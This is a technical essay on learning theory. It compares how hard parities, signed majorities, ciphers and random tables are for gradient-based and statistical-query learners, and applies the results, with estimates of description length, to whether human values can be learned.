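The first step of gradient descent does the same calculation. In a linear model with squared loss and weights that start at zero, each weight moves in proportion to the average of its input × the label. After one step on 36,000 examples, sampling noise leaves the model wrong on roughly 6.5% of inputs, but rounding every weight to +1 or −1 recovers the target exactly. If 20% of the labels were wrong, the learner would need about 100,000 examples. Reyzin notes that statistical queries can also learn half-spaces, a larger family in which the inputs can have unequal weights.

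None of this works for parity. A single input is itself a parity, so its correlation with any other parity is 0. With 36,000 examples, the 1001 averages would scatter around zero by about 0.005, and their signs would be no better than coin tosses. More elaborate queries don't help either. The SQ dimension of the parities is 2<sup>1001</sup>, or about 2.1 × 10<sup>301</sup>, so at a tolerance of 0.01 the query bound from the previous section is

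(2.1 × 10<sup>301</sup> × 0.01² − 1)/2 ≈ 10<sup>297</sup> queries.

A network with a billion weights trained for a billion steps would make 10<sup>18</sup> queries. For the signed majority, 1001 queries at a tolerance of 0.02 are enough.

The parity contains no more information than the majority. Gaussian elimination finds the parity in about a billion elementary operations from slightly more than 1001 error-free examples, far fewer than the averaging method needs for the majority.

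Both families have 2<sup>1001</sup> members, but they differ in how correlated their members are with one another. Every signed majority has a correlation of about 0.025 or −0.025 with the first input. Step 5 of Szörényi's proof implies that if *d* nearly uncorrelated functions all have a correlation of size *t* with the same function, then *d* is at most 3/*t*². The SQ dimension of the signed majorities is therefore at most about 4,700.

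### All four combinations

The two functions in the matched pair have the same length. Varying the length as well gives examples of every combination:

| | Easy for gradient methods | Hard for gradient methods |
|---|---|---|
| Short (up to a page or so of code) | A copy of one input bit | A parity on 100 bits; one output bit of a cipher with a 256-bit key |
| Long (a million bits or more) | A signed majority on a million inputs; other large sums of independent features | A random truth table on 100 bits |

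The line between short and long descriptions is arbitrary, but these examples differ greatly. The signed majority on a million inputs takes a million bits to describe and, by the calculation above, about 58 million examples to learn. The parity on 100 bits takes 100 bits to describe, 10,000 times fewer, but its query bound is about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The cipher is harder than parity in one respect, because Gaussian elimination solves parity but doesn't work on the cipher. The program consists of the cipher's public code and a secret key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the closely related case of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a much longer string. The software library JAX makes random numbers this way, by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the random seed as the key.

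Finzi and colleagues prove that, to any observer limited to polynomial time, an *n*-bit string from such a generator contains almost *n* bits of randomness and practically no structure to learn. Yet a program that includes the key can produce the same string quickly, and that program is only a little longer than the key. The string would therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity even if the definition counted running time.

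This result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. If it is correct, no efficient learner can learn pseudorandom functions, not even the contrived networks that learn parity by using very precise gradients. The parity bound needs no such assumption, but it covers only SQ learners.

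In a random truth table, a separate coin toss determines the label of each possible input. For 100 input bits, this takes 2<sup>100</sup> tosses, and the table almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. One label gives no information about any other, so a learner would have to see about 98% of the 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs to reach 99% accuracy.

An efficient learner without the key can't tell the cipher from the random table, even though the cipher can be described in perhaps a page and the table would not fit on all the world's disks. Failure to learn a target is therefore no evidence that its description is long.

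### What description length predicts about data

Description length limits how many examples a learner needs if computation is unlimited. This result is called the *Occam bound*, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states it for a learner that considers every program and returns the shortest one that agrees with all the examples.

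Suppose the target has a description of *k* bits, and call a program bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of inputs.

1. A bad program agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all *m* examples with probability below e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>.
2. At most 2<sup>*k*</sup> programs have a length of *k* bits or less, if the language is such that no program is the beginning of another.
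3. The probability that any bad program survives is therefore at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> × e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>.
4. This is at most δ when *m* is at least (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For *k* = 1001, with 1% error and 99% confidence, the formula gives (693.8 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 70,000 examples. This number is the same for the signed majority and the parity because the formula depends only on the target's length. It is only an upper limit, since both specific methods above need fewer examples.

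A yes-or-no label conveys at most one bit, so no method can exactly recover a typical *k*-bit target from far fewer than *k* labels unless it already has some information about the target.

The difficulty is the search, because a learner that tries every program would have to consider about 2<sup>1001</sup> candidates for either member of the pair. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) points out that even ten characters of ordinary text allow about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> combinations. Gradient descent avoids this search, but it lacks the guarantee that comes with trying every program.

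Their experiments show how large that loss can be. They trained BLOOM-75M, a small transformer, on 100,000 examples of the parity of ten randomly chosen bits. A Python program a few dozen characters long can compute this function, so the Occam bound guarantees at least 99.5% accuracy to a learner that finds the shortest matching program. The transformer labelled every training example correctly, but its accuracy on new inputs was 53.9% when the ten bits were chosen from 20 and 50.7% when they were chosen from 100.

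SQ theory doesn't fully explain this failure. Singhal and colleagues prove that gradient training with *b*-bit precision needs on the order of √*N*/2<sup>*b*</sup> fresh examples, where *N* is the number of possible subsets. With 20 input bits, *N* is 184,756 and √*N* is about 430, so the theorem doesn't rule out success with far fewer than 100,000 examples. The failure of one small model in this case is an empirical finding about that model and its training.

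They also tested a learner that searches for programs. They gave a large language model 100 labelled examples, had it write up to five Python programs, and kept the one that did best on another 100 examples. GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored 100% on the ten-bit parity with 100 input bits when using tools and 50.4% without them. There was enough data, since identifying ten bits out of 100 takes 44 bits of information. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives this figure, up to a constant factor, as the statistical limit for the problem.

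A short description can therefore help a learner that has a good way to choose which programs to try, but it isn't always enough. One of Singhal and colleagues' tasks was to predict a parity computed from the output of SHA-256, a public function that scrambles its input. Standard software libraries include SHA-256, so the target can be written in very little code, but no method scored above 54%.

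### Guesses at the size of human values

The Occam bound can turn an estimate of the description length of human values into an estimate of the data needed to learn them. But estimates of that length are very rough. A LessWrong post titled *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* suggests a range from 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> bytes.

The low figure is based on zookeeping and parenting. The author guesses that a competent AI could learn to look after one species of animal from about ten large books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, roughly 100 megabytes in total. A handful of good parenting books, about 10 megabytes with illustrations, can noticeably change how people raise children, so the author puts the total for parenting at around 100 megabytes too. The high figure allows for 100 heavily illustrated books of 1,000 pages each on each of 100 subjects, such as medicine,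 sociology and ecology.

A separate argument gives an upper limit of about 10 gigabytes for the length of a description of human value, assuming unlimited computing power. A program containing the human genome, the genomes of enough crop species and some facts about chemistry and climate could simulate whole societies and study what the simulated people value. This simulation has the same practical and ethical problems as Yudkowsky's evolution machine, and the author concedes that it leaves out history and social context.

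At 1% error, 10<sup>8</sup> bytes correspond to about 55 billion yes-or-no judgements, or seven from every person alive. For 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, the figure is 550 trillion, or nearly 70,000 per person. These figures apply when the learner starts with no information about people and future cases come from the same source as the training cases.

I wouldn't rely on either end of the range. A set of books can be longer or shorter than the shortest program that does the same job, because books contain much that is irrelevant and leave out what the reader already knows. The lower estimate explicitly assumes that the AI can consult a language model and a copy of the internet, so it is closer to a conditional description length than to the quantity in Yudkowsky's thesis. Much of the upper estimate is knowledge of how to achieve things, such as treating diseases, rather than knowledge of what people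 want.

Large files can also have short descriptions. AlphaZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind, learned to beat the best human players without training on human games. Finzi and colleagues note that its network is large, although the rules of the game and the training algorithm are simple to describe. Someone with the rules, the algorithm, the settings and the random seed could in principle reproduce the network.

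Better estimates could lower the upper limit, but a large lower limit may be impossible to prove. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. For any formal system of mathematics, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a description length above *L*. For typical abstract machines, *L* is often no more than a few thousand bits. A proof that human values need a million bits is therefore unlikely, even if they do need that many.

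Researchers have made more progress on conditional description length, where the program can use a trained model. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defined the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, they measured how short they could make the program when it had access to the weights of an open language model with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

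Programs of 1.2 million bits or fewer, about the size of one photograph, achieved strong results on some of the tasks. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights occupies about 112 billion bits, so almost all of the information was already in the model. Models trained only to predict text often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best performance, but once they were further trained to respond to users, much shorter programs achieved the same scores.

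These figures are upper limits, and they exclude the code of standard Python libraries. If value took 1.2 million bits to specify with the help of such a model, the Occam bound would be about 83 million judgements, far below 55 billion. But nobody has measured this for human values, and translation and arithmetic are not obviously good substitutes.

### The limit that a short description puts on SQ hardness

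Although long descriptions don't make a class SQ-hard, a class whose functions all have very short descriptions can't be SQ-hard. This result is derived here from the definition of SQ dimension rather than taken from the literature. There are 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>*k*</sup> programs of at most *k* bits, which is fewer than 2<sup>*k*+1</sup>, and each computes at most one function. The SQ dimension of a class is the size of some set of functions in the class, so it is also below 2<sup>*k*+1</sup> when every function has a description of at most *k* bits.

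With *k* = 20, the SQ dimension is below 2.1 million, and the query bound at a tolerance of 0.01 is at most about 100. That bound concerns doing slightly better than chance, but a learner can do much better on a class this small by asking for the correlation of each of the 2.1 million functions with the target. The right function has a correlation of 1, so an answer close to 1 means the learner has found the target or a function that almost always agrees with it.

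This works only if the learner knows the language, can list and run its programs, and has a time limit for programs that never finish. A learner without the compiler therefore couldn't use the invented language with a single instruction for "human value". A pretrained model could serve as part of the compiler. If 20 extra bits were enough to pick out human value from what the model already represents, the search would be practical, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs were far longer than 20 bits.

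The limit also rises quickly with *k*. For *k* = 100, it is about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>, which still allows a query bound of 10<sup>26</sup>. A hundred bits is about 14 characters of code, and any realistic description of human values would be much longer, so this argument can't show that human values are easy to learn.

Allowing descriptions longer than *n* bits does not raise the maximum SQ dimension of a class of functions on *n* bits. In a set of *d* functions whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/*d*, no function is a weighted sum of the others. Such a set can't have more members than there are possible inputs, so the SQ dimension is at most 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Parities reach that limit, and each can be described in *n* bits. The class of all functions on 100 bits includes some that need about 10<sup>30</sup> bits to describe, but its SQ dimension is 2<sup>100</sup>, the same as for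 parities.

Functions can have long descriptions without their SQ dimension being near the limit. There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> signed majorities on a million inputs, but by the earlier argument their SQ dimension is below 5 million, which is polynomial in the number of inputs.

The count also gives a bound in the other direction, but a weak one. A class with SQ dimension *d* must contain at least one function whose description is longer than log<sub>2</sub> *d* − 1 bits, which is about 99 bits for *d* = 10<sup>30</sup>. This doesn't limit how short the description of any particular member can be. The parity of all *n* bits, for example, can be described without listing which bits it includes.

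### Ease of learning and description length in natural language

These counterexamples show that neither description length nor learning difficulty implies the other, but the two could still be correlated among concepts that people use. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) compares them for quantifiers, the meanings of words such as "some", "all" and "most".

Linguists have proposed that simple quantifier words in every language have *monotone* meanings. A true sentence with a monotone quantifier stays true whenever you replace its predicate with a more general one, or else whenever you replace it with a more specific one. For example, if most dogs bark loudly, then most dogs bark. "At least 6 or at most 2" is not monotone. If two dogs bark loudly and two others bark quietly, then "at least 6 or at most 2 dogs bark loudly" is true, but "at least 6 or at most 2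 dogs bark" is false because four dogs bark.

In a 2019 experiment, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained neural networks to judge whether a quantifier was true of a given situation. The networks learned all the quantifiers but learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". A larger 2025 study generated many quantifiers from a formal grammar and found that the more monotone ones were generally easier to learn.

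Monotone quantifiers also tend to have shorter descriptions in a logical language. To compare the two explanations, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik used ease of learning and description length to predict how monotone each quantifier is. Adding ease of learning to a model that already included length improved the predictions significantly, but doing the reverse made very little difference.

They attribute part of this to the choice of language. There are 65,536 ways to classify objects that have four yes-or-no features. A logical language with nine operators can express each of them in at most eight symbols. With only "or" and "not", some need as many as 35 symbols, and the order from simplest to most complex can change. Approximating Kolmogorov complexity didn't solve the problem, because the results depended on how researchers encoded quantifiers as bits. By contrast, the quantifiers' order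 of difficulty was much the same for LSTMs and transformers, two quite different kinds of neural network.

The study supports treating length and ease of learning as separate measurements, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated. Earlier work with the same 65,536 classifications found that the logically complex ones were generally harder for networks to learn. All the quantifiers in the 2019 experiment were learnable, so they differed only in training time, and none approached the difficulty of a large parity. Someone must also choose how to represent a neural network's input, which weakens the claim that ease of learning avoids the problem of choosing a language. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik acknowledge that no ordering of difficulty can hold for every learner and every target. They expect agreement only among sufficiently general learners on sufficiently natural meanings, and they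 haven't yet worked out where that agreement ends.

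## From a class of targets to one fixed target

A class that contains a single function has an SQ dimension of 1, so the query bound sets no limit. Human value as modelled above is a single function, or one function per person. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that for any fixed function there is an "algorithm" that learns it instantly by ignoring the data and returning that function.

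An algorithm like this exists for human value, but nobody can write it. It would be at least as long as the shortest description of human value, which is very long if the complexity thesis is true. For the *full parity*, the product of all the input bits, the same kind of algorithm is one line. Description length therefore measures how much an engineer would already need to know to skip learning altogether.

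The claim "Human values are SQ-hard" is incomplete without either a class of targets that includes human value or a training set-up, meaning a network, its starting weights and an algorithm.

### A class of values that might have been

Suppose that actual human values are one of many value systems that could have existed, and a learner has to find out which. The difficulty depends on the alternatives. The SQ dimension of a class can't exceed its number of members, so small classes have low query bounds:

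| Class | SQ dimension | Query bound at a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Human value alone | 1 | None |
| The values of each of 8 billion people | At most 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | At most 400,000 |
| The values of 100 billion intelligent species | At most 10<sup>11</sup> | At most 5 million |
| Human value combined with every parity on 100 facts | 2<sup>100</sup> | About 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The 100 billion species come from Yudkowsky's imagined evolution machine. Even if no two of them agreed more often than chance, a network with a billion weights would exceed the SQ bound in one training step, so the bound can't show that training would fail.

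People's values are also substantially correlated. If everyone's judgements match some common standard in at least 60% of cases, each person has a correlation of at least 0.2 with that standard, so the SQ dimension is at most 75 by the 3/*t*² limit from the signed-majority example. The level of agreement depends on which cases are tested. It is probably much higher than 60% on everyday cases such as unprovoked assault, but it could be close to chance on a test made up entirely of contested cases.

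The class in the last row is artificial, but it contains human value. Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts describe each situation, and the function *f* gives the right judgement as +1 or −1. Each subset of the facts defines a variant of *f* that keeps *f*'s verdict when an even number of the facts in the subset are false and reverses it otherwise. Multiplying two different variants cancels *f* and leaves a parity, which averages 0 when all combinations of facts are equally common, so all 2<sup>100</sup> variants are uncorrelated.

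This construction works for any *f*. Even the rule "approve everything" belongs to an SQ-hard class, because its variants are the parities. Since every target belongs to some SQ-hard class and to some trivial one, anyone arguing that a target is hard to learn has to justify the choice of class.

One defensible choice of class is the set of targets that a training procedure must be able to handle. For example, a company whose product adapts to each customer needs training to work for every value system a customer might have. But if engineers train one network once on one set of judgements, the other targets in the class are hypothetical, and they matter only if the training would treat them in the same way as the real target.

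### Symmetry and orbits

Many standard networks treat a large set of alternative targets in the same way. In a *fully connected* network, every input feeds into every unit of the first layer, and engineers usually draw all the starting weights independently from one distribution, so nothing distinguishes input 3 from input 7 before training. Swapping those two inputs in the data has the same effect as swapping the weights attached to them, and the swapped weights were equally likely as a starting point. Each gradient step preserves this equivalence. Training therefore has the same chance of success on a target as on the same target with its inputs reordered.

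Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, use this fact to turn one target into a class. A target's *orbit* is the set of all its reorderings. A network that can learn the target must be able to learn every member of the orbit. If the orbit contains very many nearly uncorrelated functions, gradient descent can't learn all of them efficiently, so it can't learn the target efficiently either. For the parity of the first 50 bits out of 100, the orbit is the set of parities on any 50 bits. It has about 10<sup>29</sup> members, all uncorrelated.

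The theorem covers *noisy gradient descent*, which follows the true average gradient and adds a little random noise at each step. Its bound depends on the largest average squared correlation that any one function can have with a random member of the orbit, which is 1 in 10<sup>29</sup> in this example. If the step size times the cap on gradient size is 1,000 times the noise, then after a million steps the chance that the network does noticeably better than always answering 0 is below 2 in a billion.

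If the distribution of starting weights is also symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of an input makes no difference to training. For this case, Abbe and Boix-Adserà work out exactly which functions of *n* bits a fully connected network can learn slightly better than chance. The target must have a noticeable correlation with a parity on a few bits, or on all but a few. Two layers are enough to learn these functions this well, and adding more layers doesn't let the network learn any others. Parities on nearly all the bits qualify because their orbits are small. With 100 bits, for example, there are only 100 parities on 99 of them, and reordering the inputs leaves the parity on all 100 unchanged.

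Sign flips also produce a fixed target that is hard for SGD. One such target is the remainder when the sum of *n* inputs, each +1 or −1, is divided by 8. Reordering the inputs doesn't change this rule, but flipping some of their signs does. If a fully connected network with symmetric random starting weights could learn the rule from noisy labels by SGD, it could also learn it with an unknown set of inputs flipped. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that this would solve a version of learning parity with noise. If that problem is as hard as most researchers believe, no such network can learn the rule by SGD in polynomial time.

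The orbit theorem for noisy gradient descent requires the distribution of inputs to stay the same after reordering, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that real data usually don't satisfy this. If a transformer starts with random weights for every word in its vocabulary, exchanging "help" and "harm" throughout its training data would not change how well it learns. But the exchange would change which sentences are common, and the theorem requires every member of the orbit to share one distribution. A pretrained network lacks even the initial symmetry, since its weights for the two words already differ.

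### A fixed parity with Gaussian starting weights

Standard networks fail to learn the full parity in practice, and symmetry can't explain why. Abbe and Boix-Adserà left the explanation as an open problem, and Shoshani and Shamir solved it for one training set-up. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and are trained by noisy gradient descent. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The starting weights come from a normal distribution, and all inputs are equally likely. The loss is the *linear* or *correlation* loss, which is minus the average product of the network's output and the label.

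A network of this kind with *k* + 1 hidden units can compute the parity of *k* bits exactly. Shoshani and Shamir prove that training doesn't find weights that do this for any particular parity above a minimum size. With high probability, the average product of output and label stays below e<sup>−*k*/18</sup>, compared with 1 for a perfect network, unless the number of steps or another setting is exponential in *k*. The proof applies to each parity individually, so it doesn't rely on a class of targets.

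With 1,000 hidden units, a million steps, and starting weights and noise that both have a standard deviation of 1, the theorem applies to the full parity only from about 2,160 bits upwards. At that size, it guarantees that the average is below 10<sup>−52</sup>. Real training fails on much smaller parities, so the constants in the proof are probably very loose.

Gradient descent fails because the gradients are exponentially small. The gradient for a hidden unit depends on the average of the parity times an on/off signal, which is 1 when the unit's weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Shoshani and Shamir show that the square of this average, taken over random Gaussian weights, is below 6e<sup>−*k*/4</sup>. For *k* = 100, a typical value is therefore at most about 0.000009, and detecting a signal that small takes around 12 billion examples. For *k* = 200, it takes about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup>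 examples.

To prove this, they write the squared average as an average over pairs of inputs. The probability that a random unit is on for both inputs depends only on the angle between them. They expand this probability as a power series in the number of matching bits. The terms of degree below *k* cancel when multiplied by the two parities, and the remaining terms are tiny.

With gradients this small, the added noise determines almost every step, so the weights drift at random. The gradient is large in some places, such as where a unit gives equal weight to exactly the right bits. The rest of the proof shows that a random walk is very unlikely to reach any of these places within a feasible number of steps.

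These results don't cover every form of gradient descent used in practice. For the more common squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove failure only for a network with a single ReLU unit. They leave deeper networks and SGD open, although they conjecture that learning parities by SGD is hard for an extremely broad range of architectures. The conjecture can't hold for networks contrived to simulate Gaussian elimination, such as those Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon designed in 2020.

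### The same network with different starting weights

Changes that are much less contrived can also make the full parity learnable. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, compare two ways of initializing the same two-layer ReLU network. If the first-layer weights are randomly set to +1 or −1, noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss learns the full parity perfectly, and a single step is enough if the network has on the order of *n*<sup>4</sup> hidden units. If the weights are Gaussian and nothing else changes, training takes exponential time.

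When all the weights are +1 or −1, a unit's weighted sum equals *n* minus twice the number of places where the bit and the weight have opposite signs. Whether that number is odd or even determines the parity, apart from a sign fixed for each unit. The sums therefore already contain the parity, and training only has to combine them. For 101 bits, the average of the parity times a unit's on/off signal has a magnitude of about 0.04, thousands of times larger than with Gaussian weights.

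This success survives if Gaussian noise of size up to about 1/*n* is added to the initial ±1 weights, but noise above some constant size makes the hidden layer's gradients exponentially small again. What happens between those sizes is unknown. So how hard the full parity is for a two-layer network to learn depends on the initial weights, even though the parity's description stays the same.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues also define a measure of difficulty for one target and one starting network, called *gradient alignment*. It is the squared distance between the average gradient on the true labels and the average gradient on coin-toss labels. If it is exponentially small, noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss can't do better than chance in a polynomial number of steps. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, under some conditions on the network and its starting weights.

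In principle, an engineer could estimate the gradient alignment of human judgements. A clear difference between the two gradients would show that this proof of failure doesn't apply, though training could still fail for other reasons. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because even with a million examples, sampling noise of around 0.001 could hide a difference of 0.0001, which is small but not exponentially small.

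### Intermediate steps

Besides its starting weights, a learner may be given partial results in the training examples. To find a parity on 32 unknown bits out of 64 directly, it has to choose among 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> subsets. But a computer can calculate the same parity by multiplying the bits in pairs, then multiplying the 16 results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, which takes 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 products. If each example lists the correct values of all 31, the learner only needs to find which two earlier values each product combines. There are at most 4,371 pairs to consider for each product. The right pair has a correlation of 1 with the product, and the others 0.

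In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave what they describe as the first proof that neural networks can exploit this. Their recurrent network learns parities on half of the *n* input bits in a polynomial number of updates when the examples include the steps, whereas full gradient descent without the steps needs exponentially many. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. With 32 input bits, it learned the task easily when given the steps, but had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates when given only the final labels.

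Their theorem extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, even the cipher with a secret key, provided the examples give the output of every logic gate in a circuit for the function. A function with a long description can't have a small circuit, so each example of a complex value function would need labels for a very large number of steps. Wies and colleagues leave open whether labels for a handful of steps could give a similar advantage.

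The steps also have to be correct during training. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient step, using slightly more than *n*² examples, if it receives the correct earlier values at each stage. In their experiment with a parity of 32 out of 64 bits and 100,000 examples, a network trained only on final labels made no progress. Another network was also trained on the intermediate steps, but had to compute each one from its own earlier outputs. Its final answers did not improve either, because one wrong value spoils all the later ones. Adding a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were informative solved the problem.

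The finished network doesn't need to write out the steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a transformer with log<sub>2</sub> *k* layers in log<sub>2</sub> *k* stages, or five of each for a parity of 32 bits. The first stage shows all the steps. Each later stage replaces another level of products with zeros, so a layer of the network has to compute those products. At the end, the network receives only the input bits and gives the answer in one pass. The transformer is simplified, and its attention pattern already reflects the levels of the calculation.

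These theorems mostly concern parities on an unknown subset. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much more favourable learning bound for the full parity when the examples include intermediate steps than when they don't. The contrast therefore also holds for a single fixed target.

Partial help can also make a target easier to learn. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers conjecture that standard fully connected networks need at least on the order of *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup> steps to learn a parity of *k* out of *n* input bits from single examples. Revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity. With 1,000 inputs, this would reduce the conjectured minimum from about a million steps to about a thousand, ignoring constants.

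Explanations from different people may present the steps in different orders. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) proves that mixing sources of reasoning can make learning hard in some cases. But it also uses noisy parities to illustrate that identifying the source of an explanation can be hard even when the target is not hard to learn.

### Features from pretraining

A pretrained network may already represent the features that a new target depends on. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses an example from alignment research. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trained on a weaker model's outputs outperforms the weaker model. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 could do this after training on labels from GPT-2, a much smaller model.

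In Awano and Suzuki's model, a reward is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction in an *n*-dimensional space. Pretraining has identified an *s*-dimensional subspace that contains the target direction but not the direction itself. The difficulty depends on the target's information exponent *p*, where a higher exponent means that simple averages reveal less about the direction. Their simulation uses *n* = 1,024, *s* = 128 and *p* = 4. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theory gives these sample sizes:

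- With no knowledge of the subspace, SGD needs about *n*<sup>*p*−1</sup>, or 1.1 billion.
- If the starting weights lie in the subspace but the inputs come from the whole space, it needs about *n*<sup>*p*/2</sup>*s*<sup>(*p*−2)/2</sup>, or 134 million.
- If nearly all the inputs also come from the subspace and the training applies a suitable formula to the weak model's outputs, it needs about *s*<sup>3/2</sup>, or 1,450.

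Starting in the right subspace therefore accounts for only a factor of eight. Most of the improvement comes from choosing informative inputs and transforming the labels. The last figure also excludes the samples needed to train the weak model, which must already have learned the target direction almost exactly. In Awano and Suzuki's construction, that takes about 134 million samples.

In the simulation, many of the strong model's target units came close to the right direction within 10,000 steps, whereas ordinary fine-tuning hadn't finished after 20 million. Fine-tuning also damaged a related feature, because units that had represented it turned towards the new target. This is relevant to human value if value has many related components, as Frankena's list suggests. But Awano and Suzuki assume a helpful subspace rather than showing that pretraining finds one, and their main theorem covers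 only functions that give the same output when the input along the target direction changes sign. They tested it only on synthetic data.

Symmetry also shows why a subspace helps. Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution in every direction, so the network's orbit includes every rotation of the target. For a degree-4 target on the unit sphere in 1,024 dimensions, Abbe and Boix-Adserà's formula gives a best average squared correlation with a random member of the orbit of about 1 in 46 billion. If both the starting weights and the inputs stay within a 128-dimensional subspace, only rotations within that subspace matter, and the correlation rises to about 1 in 12 million.

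### Values that people describe in text

Text about values can supply both partial results and pretrained features. When people explain why breaking a promise was wrong, they often give partial results, such as whether the other person relied on the promise or had released them from it. Language models also train on large amounts of such text before anyone gives them labelled moral cases, so they probably start with some representation of consent, deception and harm. The hardness theorems for fixed targets assume random starting weights and examples with only final labels, so they don't apply to this kind of training.

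The positive theorems don't apply either, because they require correct steps, usually for every part of the calculation, and people leave out steps and sometimes invent reasons after reaching a judgement. How much this matters depends on what is missing. Suppose a judgement were a parity of 32 facts out of 64, and explanations always gave the combined result for 28 of them. The learner would still have to find a parity of five inputs (that result and the other four facts), which by the conjecture above takes around 18 million steps. If explanations covered only 16 of the 32 facts, a parity of 17 inputs would remain, and the BERT-sized transformer failed to learn a parity of 16.

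Children learn values from far fewer labelled cases than these networks use, but evolution has given them a particular starting point. Their success shows that value can be learned from that starting point, but not how hard it is for a network that starts with random weights. Heylighen observes that people rely on most values without being aware of them, so written explanations of values probably have many gaps. A gap is a serious obstacle only if the missing part behaves like a large parity, with almost no correlation to anything simpler.

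## Targets that correlate with simple features

A target can take a million bits to describe and still agree with a simple feature more often than chance, as a signed majority does with each of its inputs. A statistical query learner needs this kind of correlation to get started. Whether it can then learn the whole target depends on the part that simple features don't explain.

### Weak approximation by fixed features

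*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) studies predictors that are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. Each feature maps the input to a value between −1 and 1, and the same features must be used for every target in the class. These predictors form a polynomial-size *kernel class* if the number of features and the norm of the weight vector are both polynomial in *n*, the number of input variables. A neural network is more flexible, because training changes its features as well as their weights.

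The paper scores predictors by the hinge loss, max(1 − *yŷ*, 0), where *y* is the label and *ŷ* the prediction. A predictor that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. The features *weakly approximate* a class if there is a polynomial *p* such that, for every target in the class, some choice of weights gives a loss of at most 1 − 1/*p*(*n*). With *n* = 100 and *p*(*n*) = *n*², a loss of 0.9999 is low enough, which for a predictor with outputs of +1 and −1 means being right on 50.005% of inputs.

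Malach and colleagues prove that an efficient SQ learner can weakly learn a class, for a given distribution of inputs, if and only if some polynomial-size kernel class weakly approximates it. A short argument covers both directions:

1. Suppose that *N* features, with weights of length at most *B*, achieve a loss of 1 − γ. The hinge loss is never below 1 − *yŷ*, so the average of *yŷ* is at least γ. That average is a weighted sum of the features' correlations with the label, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality at least one of these has a size of γ/(*B*√*N*) or more. With 100 features, *B* = 10 and γ = 0.1, this is 0.001. The learner can find such a feature by making one sufficiently precise query for each.
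2. Suppose instead that an efficient weak learner exists. The SQ dimension *d* is then polynomial and, as noted earlier, every target in the class has a correlation of about 1/*d* or more with at least one of *d* fixed functions. These functions can serve as the features.

In the second step, the features are members of the class, so their descriptions can be as long as those of the targets. They are simple only in that they are few and don't depend on the target. A common standard that matches most of each person's judgements, like the one in the previous section, would count as a single feature even if nobody could write it down. The theorem is therefore compatible with the complexity of value.

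For parities, no list of features short enough to be feasible is good enough. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) had already shown that a single quantity explains both this and the failure of gradient descent. This quantity, which the paper calls the variance of a class, is the largest average squared correlation that any one feature can have with a random member of the class. For *M* uncorrelated functions, the variance is at most 1/*M*. With *N* features and weights of length at most *B*, the best loss, averaged over the class, is then at least 1 − *B*√(*N*/*M*). For the parities on 100 bits, a billion features and weights of length a million still leave an average loss above 0.9999.

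The reason is that when all the weights are zero, the slope of the loss for each weight is minus the correlation between its feature and the label. The loss is convex, so it can't fall faster than these initial slopes allow. If the correlations are tiny, no weights within the permitted length work well, and gradient descent has almost no slope to follow at the start. The paper uses the same method for "or"-of-"ands" formulas. For these, a learner that relies on correlations and must work for every input distribution needs a number of queries exponential in *n*<sup>1/3</sup>, which is close to the running time of the fastest known algorithm of any kind.

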